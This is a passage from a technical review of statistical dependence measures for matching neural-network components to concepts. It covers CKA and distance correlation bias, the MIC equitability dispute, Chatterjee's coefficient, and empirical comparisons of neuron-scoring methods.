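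Sampling bias is small for a single component. When the labels of N texts are shuffled, the squared distance correlation averages about 1/N for a component that is either on or off, and about 1.8/N for one with bell-shaped activations. With 1,000 texts, these averages are 0.001 and 0.0018, while the detector's true value is 0.35. How common the concept is does not affect these averages, but an estimate from a sample with only ten texts that contain the concept is still noisy.

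Computation is also manageable. For 10,000 texts, each full table of pairwise distances has 100 million entries, but for a single component and a 0/1 label, sorting the activations is enough to compute every average distance in the formula without building the tables.

### Choosing the kernel

A characteristic kernel guarantees only that the true HSIC is above zero for dependent variables. It does not guarantee a value large enough to notice. The signed component's CKA depends heavily on the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel:

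| Bandwidth σ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of the signed component | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

With a wide bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one over the range of the data, and the score approaches zero. With a very narrow bandwidth and graded activations, each text resembles only itself, so any component that never repeats an activation gets a CKA of about 1/√N with any label. This is another form of the infinite-precision problem, except that all such components get the same low score instead of the same high one.

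A common rule sets σ to the median distance between data points, or to a fraction of it. Kornblith and colleagues used fractions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The rule fails for sparse components such as the detector, whose activation is zero on both texts in 96% of pairs. The median distance is therefore zero, and the kernel is undefined. Taking the median of the nonzero distances avoids this, but researchers should report doing so, because another choice could give a very different score.

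Ordinary distance correlation has no bandwidth, but its exponent plays a similar role. Lowering the exponent from 1 to ½ raises the signed component's score from 0.84 to 0.94. Sejdinovic and colleagues compared exponents and kernels in simulated tests of independence. In one test, the joint distribution of two variables had ripples, and finer ripples were harder to detect. Distance covariance with an exponent of 1 did better than a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth, and smaller exponents did better still. Another test mixed independent variables by rotation, which made them dependent but uncorrelated. The Gaussian kernel did better than an exponent of 1 in that test, but exponents of ⅓ or less did better than the Gaussian kernel. They call an exponent of 1 a reasonable choice, but it was not the most powerful in either test.

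A small exponent or narrow kernel is better at finding fine patterns, and a large exponent is better at finding a shift in the average against a noisy background. For most components, a researcher doesn't know beforehand which of the two to expect. Trying several kernels and keeping the highest score can produce false positives unless the permutation test repeats the whole search for each permutation.

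Narrow kernels also need more data. In a comparison of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while CKA with a Gaussian kernel of σ = 0.2 was still slightly more variable with 30,000.

### Whole layers

CKA is best known for comparing whole representations. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used metrics for comparing networks with different designs and training. The representation learning study *MIPIC* (2026) favours it over the older canonical correlation analysis because CKA compares similarities between inputs instead of individual coordinates.

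Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear transformation of a layer cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided the inputs' activations are linearly independent. Mutual information and canonical correlation both have this limitation. CKA and distance correlation avoid it because, of these transformations, only rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling leave them unchanged, so they still depend on how much the activations vary in each direction relative to the others.

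That property makes CKA a poor test of whether a layer contains a concept. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and one of them matches the concept label exactly. Linear CKA between the layer and the label is 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If that neuron's activations were ten times as large, CKA would be 0.95. A linear probe could recover the label perfectly in both cases. A high CKA with a label therefore means that the concept accounts for much of the variation in the layer, but CKA can be low even when a probe can recover the concept perfectly.

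The low value is also hard to tell from chance, because with 1,000 texts the same layer would have an average linear CKA of about 0.02 with an unrelated label. This bias grows with the number of dimensions. In a layer with very many independent neurons, differences between individual neurons average out, so all texts are about equally far from one another. Only the distance from each text to itself, which is zero, stands out. After centring, the table of distances therefore has large negative entries on its diagonal and small positive ones everywhere else. Two unrelated layers of this kind produce almost the same table, so their plain distance correlation approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows and the number of texts stays fixed.

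A 0/1 label doesn't produce such a table, so the inflation is smaller. As neurons are added, the squared distance correlation between an unrelated layer and a label approaches 1/√(N − 1) for N texts, so distance correlation itself approaches 0.32 with 100 texts and 0.18 with 1,000. These values can still mislead a researcher who expects independent data to score near zero.

Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, proposed a modified statistic for this situation. Under independence, a transformation of it approaches Student's *t* distribution as the number of dimensions grows, which gives a test without shuffling. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) gives an unbiased estimator of the squared distance covariance, which changes the centring. For two different texts i and j, the new entry is

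distance between i and j − (sum of row i + sum of column j)/(n − 2) + sum of the whole table/((n − 1)(n − 2))

The estimator sets the diagonal to zero, adds up the products of matching entries and divides by n(n − 3). If all distinct texts are equally far apart, every entry becomes zero and the false agreement disappears. The same method works for HSIC, and putting the unbiased estimates into the formula for CKA gives debiased CKA, which can be negative when there is little or no dependence. Debiased CKA still has a small bias because it divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others.

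In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) measured the effect of debiasing CKA by comparing a random table of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 features. An approximation they quote gives a plain linear CKA of 0.07 for 10 features, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. Plain CKA approaches 1 only if both tables have far more features than samples. Debiased CKA stayed near zero at every feature count.

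The same problem occurs in real data. In a comparison of two image networks with recordings of people's brain activity, plain CKA was high even after the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. For magnetoencephalography, the shuffled and original recordings gave equal scores. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For the original recordings, it was positive only with functional MRI, and even then it was small. A researcher using only plain CKA could have reported a strong similarity between the networks and the brain that had nothing to do with what people saw.

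The unbiased estimator also makes large datasets easier to handle. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes HSIC on small batches of inputs and averages the results, which avoids keeping the activations for the whole dataset in memory. With the plain estimator, each batch's estimate would have small-sample bias, and averaging would not remove it.

Extreme points can distort linear CKA even after debiasing. Davari and colleagues, as cited by Murphy and colleagues, showed that shifting a subset of the points can change CKA almost arbitrarily without changing the network's behavior. For example, suppose the activations of a few texts are moved far in a direction that later layers ignore. The largest difference between texts is then whether they were shifted, and linear CKA mostly measures how well the layer being compared reflects that difference. A simple check is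 to recompute the score without the most extreme texts. A Gaussian kernel also gives some protection, because the distance it generates stops growing once two texts are far apart.

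## The dispute over equitability

The signed component's activation determines the label without error, yet its distance correlation is 0.84 and its Pearson correlation is 0, because both scores depend on the shape of a relationship as well as its noise. This matters most when a researcher ranks thousands of component–concept pairs and has time to examine only a few dozen. *Equitability, interval estimation, and statistical power* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015) points out that tests of independence are little help here, because they can flag far more pairs than anyone could follow up. The researcher needs to rank pairs by strength, and if straight-line relationships score higher than equally noisy curved ones, the curved ones may never reach the top of the list.

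In 2011, David Reshef, Yakir Reshef and colleagues named the missing property "equitability" in the journal *Science*. A measure is equitable if it gives similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different shapes. They also introduced the maximal information coefficient (MIC) and reported simulations in which it was much more equitable than mutual information. Most of the later dispute was about what "equally noisy" means.

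### How MIC works

MIC comes from laying grids over a scatter plot of the two variables. For n points, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a grid size, such as three columns by two rows.
2. Try different positions for the grid lines. For each, compute the plug-in mutual information between column and row from the share of points in every cell.
3. Keep the highest value for that grid size and divide it by log₂ of the number of columns or the number of rows, whichever is smaller. No grid of that size can give more information than this, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
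4. Repeat for every grid size with fewer than n^0.6 cells. MIC is the highest result.

Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2013), in *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons*, tested the coefficient without the search in step 2 or the division in step 3. Without the division, a wave cannot score above 1 bit because it fits best into a grid with two rows and many columns, while a rising curve can use many rows and score higher. Without the search, waves of varying length score too low because evenly filled columns don't line up with their peaks.

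MIC also needs a limit on the number of cells. Kinney and Atwal (2013) note in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* that without one, a grid with two columns and a separate row for every point would give any data set with distinct values a MIC of 1. The exponent 0.6 prevents this, but it is a rule of thumb.

### The impossibility proof

Suppose Y = f(X) + noise. R² is the squared correlation between f(X) and Y. It equals 1 when there is no noise and normally falls towards 0 as the noise grows. In the journal version of their paper, Kinney and Atwal (2014) call a measure R²-equitable if its score depends only on R², in the same way for every function f. They prove that a measure can meet this definition only if it gives every relationship the same score.

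The proof uses the fact that the same data can have more than one f. Suppose X takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often and Y is an exact copy of X. With f(X) = X there is no noise, so R² is 1. But one could also choose a function h that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 2, 4, 1 and 3, and call the remainder noise:

| X | Y | h(X) | "Noise", Y − h(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
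| 3 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

The correlation between h(X) and Y is zero, so R² is now 0. The data are the same as when R² was 1, so an R²-equitable measure must give both cases the same score. Kinney and Atwal's general version of the argument starts from Y = X + noise and replaces X with any one-to-one function of X. These replacements change R² but not the data, so the score can't depend on R².

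The proof is correct, but it needs a very broad definition of noise. Kinney and Atwal allow the noise to depend on f(X) in any way, as long as it doesn't otherwise depend on X. In the table, X completely determines the noise term, so few people would call it noise.

### The replies

Murrell, Murrell and Murrell answered in a letter to the same journal that R²-equitability can be satisfied under a different definition. One natural change is to require the noise to average zero at every value of X. This rules out h in the example. The only possible f(X) is then the average of Y at each value of X, and R² becomes

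R² = variance of the average of Y given X / total variance of Y

Statisticians call this the correlation ratio. The joint distribution of X and Y determines it, so it is itself an R²-equitable measure. However, it can be zero even when X and Y are dependent, as when X is the label and Y is the signed component's activation.

In *Reply to Murrell et al* (2014), Kinney and Atwal answered that a narrower definition of noise makes equitability a weaker requirement. They are right, but a weaker requirement can still be worth having. The exchange established that no useful measure is perfectly R²-equitable under the broad definition, and that this result doesn't extend to every narrower definition.

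Reshef and colleagues raised a different objection, that they had never claimed MIC was perfectly equitable, only that it was more equitable than the alternatives. In *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient*, Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015) compare the situation to hard computing problems, where approximate methods can still be useful despite a proof that a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. Kinney and Atwal replied that nobody could falsify a claim of approximate equitability.

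This is a fair criticism of the informal definition, because "similar scores" could mean almost anything without a stated tolerance, a set of functions and a type of noise. But it is possible to test whether MIC is more equitable than mutual information on particular functions at a particular sample size, and Kinney and Atwal had done so themselves. Later work mostly treated equitability as approximate. *An improved algorithm for the maximal information coefficient and its application* (2021), for example, accepts that perfect equitability doesn't exist and compares variants of MIC on 13 functions with 500 points each.

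### Self-equitability

Kinney and Atwal proposed a replacement that doesn't mention R². A symmetric measure D is self-equitable if

D(X; Y) = D(f(X); Y)

whenever Y depends on X only through f(X). If only the size of an activation is related to a concept, for example, then discarding the sign should leave the score unchanged.

Mutual information meets this condition. By the data processing inequality, replacing X with f(X) can't raise the mutual information with Y. Since Y depends on X only through f(X), the replacement can't lower it either, so the two values are equal. Distance correlation fails the condition, because taking the signed component's absolute value raises the score from 0.84 to 1.

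MIC also fails to be equitable. Kinney and Atwal give three relationships that differ only by one-to-one rearrangements of the X and Y values. All three have 1.5 bits of mutual information, but their MIC values are 1.0, 0.95 and 0.75. MIC can miss noise entirely. It is 1 when the points lie on a diagonal line, and still 1 when they are spread evenly over two squares along the diagonal, where knowing X narrows Y only to one half of its range.

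Self-equitability is a clear condition, but it doesn't guarantee that equal scores mean equal noise, which is what a researcher ranking components originally wanted. Kinney and Atwal acknowledge that even the negative of mutual information satisfies it. Self-equitability also requires the score to stay the same under every one-to-one relabelling of activations, the property that causes the infinite-precision problem.

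Ding and Li (2013), in *Copula Correlation*, consider a different kind of noise, where some share of the points lie exactly on a curve and the two variables are independent in the rest. For continuous variables, mutual information is then infinite whether that share is 10% or 90%. Their measure equals the share. It is defined as half the total absolute difference between the joint distribution of the ranks and the distribution expected under independence.

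### Simulations with different noise

Kinney and Atwal reran the 2011 simulations of 21 functions with 5,000 points per function instead of 250 to 1,000. Functions that only rise or only fall had systematically higher MIC than equally noisy functions that do both, a difference that random scatter had hidden in the smaller samples. The 2011 study had estimated mutual information using the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues with k = 6, which averages over fine detail. When Kinney and Atwal used k = 1 and 5,000 points, nearly all of the unequal treatment attributed to mutual information disappeared.

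In 2013, Reshef and colleagues compared MIC with mutual information estimated at both settings of k, using 500 and 5,000 points and six models of noise. At 500 points, MIC was more equitable in every model. With k set to 1, mutual information estimates varied widely between repeated samples of the same relationship. At 5,000 points, the two measures were similarly equitable when the noise affected only Y, but MIC was more equitable whenever there was noise in X. When all the noise was in X, mutual information estimates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by up to 0.88 between relationships with equal R². Samples of 20,000 points gave similar results, so the small sample size was not the cause.

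These findings are largely compatible. Kinney and Atwal tested only vertical noise, where larger samples favour mutual information, and their definition of self-equitability excludes horizontal noise. They argue that no measure could be perfectly equitable with horizontal noise either, because the score would change with the noise in X while R² stayed the same. That objection doesn't apply to Reshef and colleagues' R², which compares Y with the function's value at the noisy X, so horizontal noise lowers it too.

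For network components, the direction of the noise depends on which variable the researcher treats as the response. A network computes its activations exactly, but raters make mistakes in labels. Those mistakes are vertical noise, as in Kinney and Atwal's tests, if the researcher predicts the label from the activation, and horizontal noise if the researcher treats the activation as a response to the concept.

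Kinney and Atwal also found that over 99% of the MIC values in their equitability tests came from grids with only two rows or two columns, where the divisor is 1. They conclude that these tests provide almost no evidence about the effect of normalisation. That conclusion seems too strong, because without the division, larger grids would often have had the highest score and been selected instead.

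### Power

A measure can be equitable and still be poor at detecting weak dependence. In a comment on the 2011 paper, Simon and Tibshirani reported that MIC had substantially less power than distance correlation, where power is the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists.

Kinney and Atwal found the same in tests with 320 points. They simulated straight-line, parabolic, wave-shaped, circular and checkerboard relationships, with 500 data sets at each of 25 noise levels. They counted a dependence as detected when the statistic exceeded 95% of its values on shuffled data. MIC had relatively low power on every shape except the wave. Distance correlation was nearly as powerful as Pearson correlation on the straight line and had substantial power on every other shape except the checkerboard. Mutual information estimated with k = 20 was best or nearly best on all the curved shapes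 but clearly weaker on the straight line, which Kinney and Atwal consider the most realistic case.

Reshef and colleagues accept that MIC has lower power but regard detection as a separate task from ranking. *Detecting Trivariate Associations in High-Dimensional Datasets* repeats a warning from Simon and Tibshirani that low power would lead to false positives. With a correct cutoff, low power does not make a test of two independent variables more likely to give a false positive. But a low-power test detects fewer real relationships, so false positives make up a larger share of its positive results.

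Other researchers tried to improve MIC's power. *The Generalized Mean Information Coefficient* (2013) replaces the maximum over grid sizes with an adjustable average. This increased power but may have reduced equitability, and distance correlation was still more powerful for many shapes of relationship.

### Equitability as a kind of power

Starting in 2015, Reshef and colleagues defined approximate equitability precisely. A researcher chooses a set of relationships, such as particular functions with a given type of noise, and a property to recover, such as R². For any observed score, the interpretable interval is the range of R² values that could plausibly have produced it. If a score of 0.5 could come from a curve with an R² of 0.2 or a line with an R² of 0.8, the interval is wide and the score gives little information about the noise. A measure is more equitable when these intervals are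 narrower.

An interpretable interval resembles a confidence interval, except that more data may not shrink it to a point, because two relationships with the same R² but different shapes can have different scores even with unlimited data. This problem disappears when the set of relationships is narrow enough. For jointly normal variables, mutual information and distance correlation each determine the squared correlation exactly, so both are perfectly equitable.

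Reshef and colleagues prove that narrow intervals are equivalent to a form of statistical power. An ordinary test of independence can only detect whether a relationship exists. With an equitable statistic, researchers can also test whether R² exceeds a threshold such as 0.3 without knowing the relationship's shape. This largely answers the complaint about falsifiability, because anyone can measure the width of the intervals for a stated set of relationships and sample size. But researchers still have to choose the set, and a measure can do well on one set and badly on another.

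Reshef and colleagues also developed two new statistics. MICe estimates the same quantity as MIC, but it can be computed exactly and efficiently, whereas the original software only approximated MIC. TICe adds up the results for all grid sizes instead of keeping the highest. In *An empirical study of the maximal and total information coefficients* (2018), they found that TICe was among the most powerful tests of independence. They recommend using TICe to discard pairs that show no clear dependence, then ranking the rest by MICe. They also found evidence of a trade-off between power and equitability. Kinney and Atwal had seen a similar trade-off in the nearest-neighbour method, where a larger k improved power but made the estimates less self-equitable.

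### Chatterjee's coefficient

In 2021, the statistician Sourav Chatterjee proposed a much simpler coefficient. Sort the n points by X and let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th point's Y value. Without ties, the coefficient is

ξ = 1 − 3 × (sum of |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ|) / (n² − 1)

If Y is a smooth function of X, neighbours in the sorted list have similar Y values, so the sum is small and ξ is close to 1. The population value of ξ is 0 only when the variables are independent and 1 only when X determines Y. Unlike MIC, ξ doesn't require choosing a grid, and it can change when X and Y are swapped.

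When Y is a 0/1 label, the version of ξ for tied values can be computed by sorting the texts by activation, breaking ties at random, and counting how often the label changes from one text to the next. In the running example, a component independent of the concept would produce about 198 changes, and ξ is 1 − (changes / 198). The signed component has 50 texts with the concept at each end of the list, so the label changes only twice and ξ is 0.99. The detector produces about 129 changes and the topic component about 180, which gives ξ values of 0.35 and 0.09.

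Chatterjee acknowledged that the coefficient has less power than other tests for smooth relationships without oscillations. Shi, Drton and Han later proved that it can't detect some weak dependence that older rank-based tests can, however large the sample. In the running example, weak dependence is hard to detect because ξ estimates the squared correlation when the share of texts with the concept rises in a straight line with the activation, and squaring a small correlation makes it much smaller. With 10,000 texts, ξ varies by about 0.01 by chance, so a component with graded activations needs a correlation of about 0.13 to reach the usual 5% cutoff. A test based on Pearson correlation needs only about 0.02. This is a serious weakness when searching for faint dependence but matters much less when ranking strong components.

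### When the label is 0 or 1

Most of the dispute does not apply to a 0/1 label. Suppose first that the label is the explaining variable. A function of the label has only two values, f(0) and f(1), and a straight line passes through any two points, so every such function is linear and R² is the squared Pearson correlation. The impossibility proof no longer works, because replacing the label with a one-to-one function of it leaves R² unchanged. The signed component is still a problem for correlation, because it depends on the label without any change in its average, rather than because f has an unusual shape.

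If the activation is the explaining variable, the shape of the relationship matters again. The best prediction of the label is the share of texts with the concept at each activation, which can rise, fall or, as with the signed component, do both. R² is then the correlation ratio, which is 0.35 for the detector, 0.09 for the topic component and 1 for the signed component. For a 0/1 label, the ratio is zero only when the label and activation are independent, because only then is that share the same at every activation. The ratio is therefore perfectly R²-equitable and can detect every kind of dependence. Chatterjee's coefficient estimates it directly, whereas computing it from the average label at each activation would require grouping the activations first, since the result would be 1 if every text had a different activation.

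MIC doesn't have this property. With a two-valued label, the grid needs at most two bins on the label's side, so the divisor is 1 and MIC is just the mutual information after binning. It can't exceed the label's entropy, so even a perfect detector has a MIC of only 0.081 at 1% prevalence, compared with 1 in a balanced set. Reshef and colleagues considered dividing by the smaller of the two entropies instead, but decided against it because the score could then jump from 0 to 1 when a group grew from nothing to a tiny share of the data. That choice makes MIC values hard to compare for rare concepts. *Understanding the Performance of Deep Computer Vision Models* (2026), which searches for properties of vision models that predict their accuracy, keeps those with a distance correlation or MIC above 0.20. No component could pass such a threshold on MIC for a concept at 1% prevalence.

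Even at a fixed prevalence, equal R² doesn't mean equal MIC:

| Component, at 1% prevalence | R² | MIC and mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on 35 of the 100 texts with the concept and no others | 0.35 | 0.024 |
| Detector | 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Fires on all 100 texts with the concept and 180 others | 0.35 | 0.054 |

The last component's score is more than twice the first's because mutual information penalises misses more than false alarms here.

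Searching for the best grid also inflates MIC in finite samples. With 10,000 texts and a two-valued label, the default limit on grid size allows up to 125 columns. If a component has a different activation on every text, an exact search could put 62 of the 100 texts that contain the concept in columns of their own. The component's MIC would then be at least 0.045, higher than the detector's, even if the component were independent of the concept. The standard software searches less thoroughly and would give a lower score, but a researcher would still need to compare that score with the component's scores on shuffled labels.

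### Graded concepts

The dispute is still relevant when a concept comes in degrees. Suppose raters score texts from 0 to 10 for how dangerous they are, with all eleven ratings equally common. One component's activation equals the rating. Another responds to how far the rating is from 5, so it is strongest on clearly safe and clearly dangerous texts. A third fires only at 8 or above. The rating determines all three activations exactly:

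| Activation | R², rating explains activation | R², activation explains rating | Distance correlation | Mutual information (bits) | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the rating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 1.00 |
| Distance of the rating from 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 2.55 | 0.99 |
| Fires at 8 or above | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the rating is the explanatory variable, all three relationships are noiseless, and an equitable measure should score them alike. MIC comes closest to doing this among the symmetric measures in the table. Chatterjee's coefficient, calculated in that direction, has a true value of 1 for all three.

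But a person monitoring a network needs to predict the rating from the activation. The distance component responds the same way to ratings of 0 and 10, so the best prediction is always 5 and R² is 0. In that direction, MIC's nearly equal scores are misleading, while the squared Pearson correlation happens to match R² exactly. MIC and mutual information give the same value in both directions, so neither can match R² in both. A researcher who wants equally noisy relationships to score alike therefore has to decide first whether to predict the activation from the concept or the concept from the activation.

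## Comparisons of the measures on the same components

How much the shape of a relationship matters in practice depends on which shapes real components produce. Several studies have compared different measures on the same neurons, and their results seem to conflict. Correlation usually did about as well as more complex measures in artificial networks, but in mouse brains it missed almost half of the relationships that mutual information found.

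### Damaging the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues made the widest comparison, with 18 scores. They reasoned that a good score should be highest when the labels match exactly what a component responds to, so it should fall when the labels become less accurate. Their missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, as if a researcher had described a component that responds to all cats as responding to "black cats". Their extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the researcher had described a component that responds only to dogs as responding to "animals".

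On average, the two tests would change the detector's scores as follows:

| Score of the detector | Original labels | Half deleted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| IoU | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.031 |

The doubling has almost no effect on precision, because nearly all the extra labels are on texts where the component is inactive. The deletion doesn't change recall and hardly changes AUC. It turns forty hits into false alarms, but there are almost 10,000 other texts without the label, so the false alarm rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.4%. The topic component had a higher AUC than the detector for the same reason.

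Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on eight sets of components, including output neurons of image classifiers and of GPT-2, hidden neurons of two image networks, and units trained to detect features of birds. They also simulated ideal components that fire exactly when the concept is present. After rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1, they counted a measure as passing if its score fell by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases in every test.

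Another comparison used components whose concept is known, such as the output neuron for a particular breed of dog. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a component with a concept and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. They summarised the result as the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pairing outscores every incorrect one. The table gives averages over the real components. In rows marked "reversed", the label predicts the activation rather than the activation predicting the label.

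| Score | Fell when half the labels were deleted | Fell when the labels were doubled | Result on known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Area under precision-recall curve, reversed | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, reversed | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
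| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Mean difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

The first four scores and F1 passed. The table's reversed AUC and precision, called "AUC" and "recall" in the study, failed the extra-labels test. The usual AUC failed the missing-labels test instead.

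Correlation had the best average on known concepts, ranking first in five of the ten settings and never below third. Cosine similarity, which is correlation without subtracting the averages, was close behind but has a serious flaw. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird units, its result on them fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results of the other measures did not change. Adding a constant does not matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it.

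Spearman correlation came last, probably because output neurons give tiny positive values on nearly every input, and these values hurt it in the same way as the noise added to the detector.

### Why rare concepts cause the failures

The simulated components show that most of the failures come from low prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, both AUC and accuracy fell in every run of both tests, but at 0.1%, neither fell noticeably when half the labels were removed.

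For an ideal component and a rare concept, deleting half the labels leaves the hit rate at 1 but makes labels half as common as firings, so the correlation drops from 1 to about √½, or 0.71. Doubling the labels halves the hit rate and makes labels twice as common as firings, so the correlation drops to about ½ × √2, which is also 0.71. Neither result depends on how rare the concept is. Deleting half the labels lowers AUC by about a quarter of the prevalence, which is 0.0025 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.00025 at 0.1%. The一second difference is below the cutoff. The cutoff is arbitrary, but a difference that small would be hard to see in any realistic sample.

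The known concepts fit this explanation. Each bird feature appeared in at least 5% of the images, and AUC ranked second on one set of bird units and third on the other. On one of these sets, it scored slightly higher than correlation (0.896 against 0.888).

Precision has a different problem when some concepts contain others. A neuron that fires only on beagles has perfect precision for "beagle", "dog" and "animal", so precision doesn't show which of the three describes it. On the output neurons for 1,000 kinds of object, precision and correlation both came within 0.002 of a perfect result. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, each with its own unit, correlation still reached 0.94, but precision fell to 0.08.

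A score that is insensitive to missing labels is sometimes useful. For example, a researcher may compare texts that a language model wrote to contain the concept with ordinary texts that nobody has checked, some of which will also contain it. These missing labels barely change AUC and mean difference, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that most evaluations based on generated inputs use such scores. But these scores also barely change when a component responds to far more than the concept, so a researcher who relies on them needs a second score that is sensitive to this.

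### What the 18 scores leave out

The 18 measures did not include distance correlation, HSIC or the standard estimators of mutual information. The only one related to information was weighted pointwise mutual information, which considers only the inputs with the highest activations. It scored 0.80 on known concepts and passed the label tests with some settings but not others.

One can calculate how the missing measures would have done on the ideal components. Distance correlation and CKA would pass, because with 0/1 variables they depend only on the Pearson correlation. Mutual information in bits would fail at the lowest prevalence in the simulation, 1 in 10,000, where the label's entropy is only 0.0015 bits and the score therefore falls by less than 0.001 in both tests. Dividing by the label's entropy solves this, because the normalised score drops from 1 to 0.87 when half the labels disappear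 and to 0.46 when the number of labels doubles.

No such calculation is possible for the real components. The known concepts favour correlation because these units were trained to rise when their concept is present, and most are close to zero otherwise. Unlike the signed component, they have almost no room to respond in the other direction. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. Their label tests did include hidden neurons, but for those the "correct" concept was the one with the highest IoU, which was one of the scores being tested.

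### Choosing neurons for a probe

In the earlier paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared how well different scores find the best neurons for a given concept. They studied seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 concepts, such as programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations. They used each score to pick neurons, trained a linear probe on those neurons alone, and measured the probe's F1 score on held-out data.

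| Way of choosing neurons | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information (nearest neighbours) | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Optimal sparse probe | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |
| Weights of a sparse linear probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

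The optimal sparse probe searches for the best set of neurons jointly instead of scoring each one separately. With a single neuron it did no better than subtracting two averages, but with eight it did slightly better. Absolute correlation is not in the table, but it would have picked the same neurons as the F-statistic. Mutual information took about a hundred times as long as either simple score and did no better.

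However, the experiment's design made a different result unlikely. To save computation, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, and only 50 for the optimal probe. This step would have discarded a neuron like the signed component, whose average is the same with and without the concept, before its mutual information was computed. Even if the neuron had been kept, the final linear probe could not have used it. The experiment therefore shows that mutual information adds little among neurons whose averages already differ, but it can't show how many neurons encode the concept without such a difference.

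Mean difference tied for first place in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues but did poorly in the one by Oikarinen and colleagues, where the task was different. Gurnee and colleagues fixed the concept and compared neurons, and between a tenth and a half of the examples in their datasets were positive. Oikarinen and colleagues had to choose between narrow and broad descriptions of the same component, often for much rarer concepts, and mean difference is bad at making that choice.

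Testing neuron rankings with a probe also favours ranking methods that work like probes. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues demonstrated this on BERT with part-of-speech labels in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They trained a linear classifier on the 30 neurons that each method ranked highest. Accuracy was 95% for neurons chosen by a linear probe, 92% for mean difference and 91% for IoU. Thirty random neurons gave 81%, and a hundred random neurons gave 92%.

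Fan and colleagues measured how much six methods of ranking neurons agreed on three language models. The best methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons, and mean difference agreed most with the others. Agreement is some evidence that the neurons matter, but methods can also miss the same neurons. Three of the six were linear probes that differed only in how they penalised large weights. Like mean difference, they would all have missed the signed component.

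### Matching neurons between networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared correlation with mutual information on pairs of neurons, without concept labels. They trained four image networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then looked for each neuron's counterpart in another network, mainly by correlation. Because correlation can miss some kinds of dependence, they repeated the matching with mutual information. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, and they concluded that correlation was adequate.

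The seven unchanged pairs at the top of the list are reassuring only for strong matches. The best pairs in that layer had correlations close to 1, so the two neurons in each pair were nearly copies of each other, and any reasonable measure would find them. The worst-matched neurons had correlations of about 0.3 with their closest counterparts. These neurons could have a curved relationship that correlation misses, and the top pairs are no evidence of whether they do.

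### Neurons in mice

Correlation did much worse in a comparison from neuroscience. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while 16 mice explored an arena with four objects. The neurons carried a protein that glows when they are active. For each neuron, the researchers measured how its brightness depended on 17 behavioural variables. Some were continuous, such as speed and head direction, and others were either present or absent, such as rearing or touching an object.

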